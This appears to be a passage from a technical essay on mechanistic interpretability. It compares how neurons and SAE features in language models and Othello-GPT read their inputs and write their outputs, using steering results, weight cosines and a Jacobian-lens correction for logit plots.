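Two features in Gemma-2 2B show the contrast. One, in layer 8, fires on words such as "primary", which are also its top projected tokens. Its input score is 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. Strengthening it a lot makes the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The other, in layer 22, has "hair" and its variants as its top tokens, an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Strengthening it by the right amount makes the model write about a girl's hair in an otherwise normal sentence.

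Arad and colleagues sampled 100 residual-stream features from every layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9B. In the first half of each model, input scores were mostly high and output scores near zero. In the last third, it was the other way round. In between, both scores were low.

Few features had both a high input score and a high output score, and those that did were harder to interpret than their scores suggest. One feature in layer 18 has "contact" as its top projected token, an input score of 0.87 and an output score of 0.22. When the researchers strengthened it, the model repeatedly wrote "lenses", which is also among the feature's top projected tokens. The feature seems to represent that the last word was "contact", and so promotes a word that often follows it.

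A feature can have a low input score even when its inputs and outputs agree. A language model predicts the next token, so a feature that promotes "hair" should often fire on the word before it, perhaps "her" or "brown". In Othello, the promoted move must differ from the last one. L5N1393 promotes C0 when C0 is empty, so the last move cannot have been C0, and the neuron's input score would be zero even though its board summary and logit plot support the same move. The scores of Arad and colleagues show only that few features both mark a word the model has just processed and promote that word, not that the two views generally conflict.

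### Choosing features for steering

People who want to steer a model towards a concept often choose an SAE feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Arad and colleagues tested whether the output score is a better guide. They steered the model with each feature and counted how many listed tokens appeared in each short generated text. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Removing as many features at random as this cutoff removes made no significant difference.

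Part of this gain comes from the measure itself, because the output score and the success count use the same list of tokens. Later layers averaged only about 0.8 without any selection, so picking later layers doesn't explain all of the gain.

AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, is a more independent test. Its score combines how well the text expresses the concept, how fluent it is and how well it follows the instructions. Arad and colleagues used SAE features from two layers of Gemma-2 9B:

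| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench's creators reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold, which is roughly the gain over AxBench's original figures. Selection improved the score by 86% in layer 20 and 21% in layer 31 compared with their own rerun. Selection also drops the concepts whose features have low output scores, whereas the other methods' scores include every concept. The output score is still useful for choosing features, but asking the model for the concept worked about twice as well.

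### Comparing input and output weights directly

Activating texts and projected tokens are indirect evidence of how a neuron's inputs relate to its outputs. Gerstner and Schütze instead computed the cosine similarity between each neuron's input and output weights, which requires no texts and covers every neuron in a model. A neuron strengthens the direction it detects if the cosine is near 1 and weakens it if the cosine is near −1.

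Neurons in the 12 models studied multiply two signals, so each has two input directions. In Llama-3.2-3B, about a quarter of the neurons write along at least one of their input directions, by a loose standard (a cosine of at least 0.5 in absolute value). In layers 7 to 11, the share reaches half. More than 80% of these neurons strengthen one input direction only when the other, largely separate direction is also present.

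Input weights can distinguish neurons whose lists of promoted tokens look equally simple. In OLMo-7B, L28N4737 reinforces an existing prediction by promoting "review" when the model already favours that word. L29N10900 adds an alternative by promoting "these" when the residual stream favours words such as "today" or "nowadays" but not "these", perhaps because "these days" would also fit.

The typical pattern across layers may not hold in Othello-GPT, whose neurons have only one input direction. GPT-2's neurons also have only one, and Gerstner and Schütze point out that the ones that weaken what they detect are mostly in its earlier layers, whereas in their 12 models such neurons tend to be in later layers.

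In *Reader–Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026) trained language models with GELU neurons, the type Othello-GPT has. They compared each neuron's output weights with the average direction in which a small change to the residual stream would increase its activation. In their largest models, with 405 million parameters, 83.2% of neurons had output weights that pointed away from that direction, up from half before training. Among the 16 neurons in each layer whose output weights were most strongly related to that direction, the share was 98.5%.

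Training produces this pairing between a neuron's input and output weights. When Oh and colleagues swapped the output weights between neurons and resumed training, the output weights changed to fit the input weights of their new neurons. Most neurons affected the output through later layers. Only a few, mainly in the last layers, had a visible direct effect on the logits, so a token list like VocabProj's describes the main effect of only a minority of neurons in such models.

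A weight cosine measures something different from a comparison of a board summary with a logit plot. The input and output weights of L5N1393 both relate to a move to C0, but their cosine could still be close to zero, because the conditions for a move and the move itself can have different directions.

### Estimating the effect through later layers

The logit plot treats later layers as if they passed a neuron's output on unchanged. For neurons that act mainly through those layers, a better plot would include an estimate of what the layers do. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains that a layer can store a concept along any direction that later layers can use, and that only the last layers have to match the unembedding.

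In July 2026, Anthropic introduced an alternative, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It starts with the question of how a small change to the residual stream at layer ℓ would change the final residual stream. The answer for one text is a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian. Averaging it over 1,000 texts gives one matrix for the layer:

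J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ and h_final is the final residual stream. The average covers the current token position and later ones, so the lens picks up words the model may produce later as well as the next word.

Anthropic uses the lens to interpret whole activations, but the same matrix could correct a logit plot for a single neuron:

ordinary logit plot: u_s · w_out

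corrected plot: u_s · (J_ℓ w_out)

The two plots are identical for a neuron in the last layer. They would also be identical for a neuron in an earlier layer if later layers had no effect, because J_ℓ would leave w_out unchanged. In earlier layers, the corrected plot estimates the neuron's total effect on each logit for an average text, to the extent that small changes predict larger ones.

Anthropic found the lens's results noisy and largely uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, the results in Claude Sonnet 4.5 are most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through the layers. *U-Space* (2026) describes a variant, the R-Lens, that computes the derivatives differently and gives cleaner results in earlier layers. The basic version of the lens also covers only concepts that correspond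 to a single token.

In Othello-GPT, the single-token limit would not matter, because every move is one token, but the averaging would. When an early neuron marks C4 as theirs, the move that becomes legal varies from board to board, so the corrected plot should show small increases on many squares around C4. It should also show decreases two squares away, because a move there could have captured the disc in between if C4 had held the player's own disc. This pattern would be more informative than a blank logit plot, but it would not show which move the neuron supports on a given board.

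The average should also leave out later positions, or at least separate them by whose turn it is. "Mine" and "theirs" swap with every turn, so effects on successive moves could partly cancel. Anthropic tested a version of the lens that uses only the current position and found similar results in language models, but the choice could matter much more for Othello-GPT.

### Differences between the two settings

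Othello-GPT has 60 move logits, so a logit plot can show all of them. A language model has tens of thousands, and researchers usually look at the top 20 or 50. That list can miss a neuron whose effect is small and spread over the whole vocabulary, such as an entropy neuron.

A larger vocabulary also produces more extreme values by chance. If a neuron's output weights were random and its scores roughly followed a bell curve, the highest of 60 scores would typically be about 2.3 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of GPT-2's 50,257 about 4.2. A top token in a language model therefore has to stand out more than a bright square does to be equally strong evidence. But a list of top tokens such as "hair", "Hair" and "hairs" is unlikely to be a coincidence, and a single bright square can't be checked in this way.

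Gemma-2 2B also has more layers than Othello-GPT, 26 rather than eight, so each Othello-GPT layer corresponds to about three Gemma layers. If the results of Arad and colleagues scaled with depth, features with a strong effect on the output would become common around layer 5 of Othello-GPT. Its neurons begin to promote moves strongly at roughly that layer, but the match is loose because Othello-GPT's early layers have to compute the board state, which isn't given in the input.

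The most useful difference is that Othello has known rules. Tests of neuron descriptions in language models need one model to write the description and another to judge it, and both add noise. In Othello-GPT, a researcher could look at the boards that activate a neuron, find the move that is legal most often relative to its base rate, and predict that the neuron raises that move's logit. The logit plot would give a second prediction of the move and direction. The researcher could then set the neuron to a high activation on a few hundred new boards and record which logit changes most, and in which direction, to see how often each prediction is right. The test could give separate rates for each layer, and for the move and the direction.
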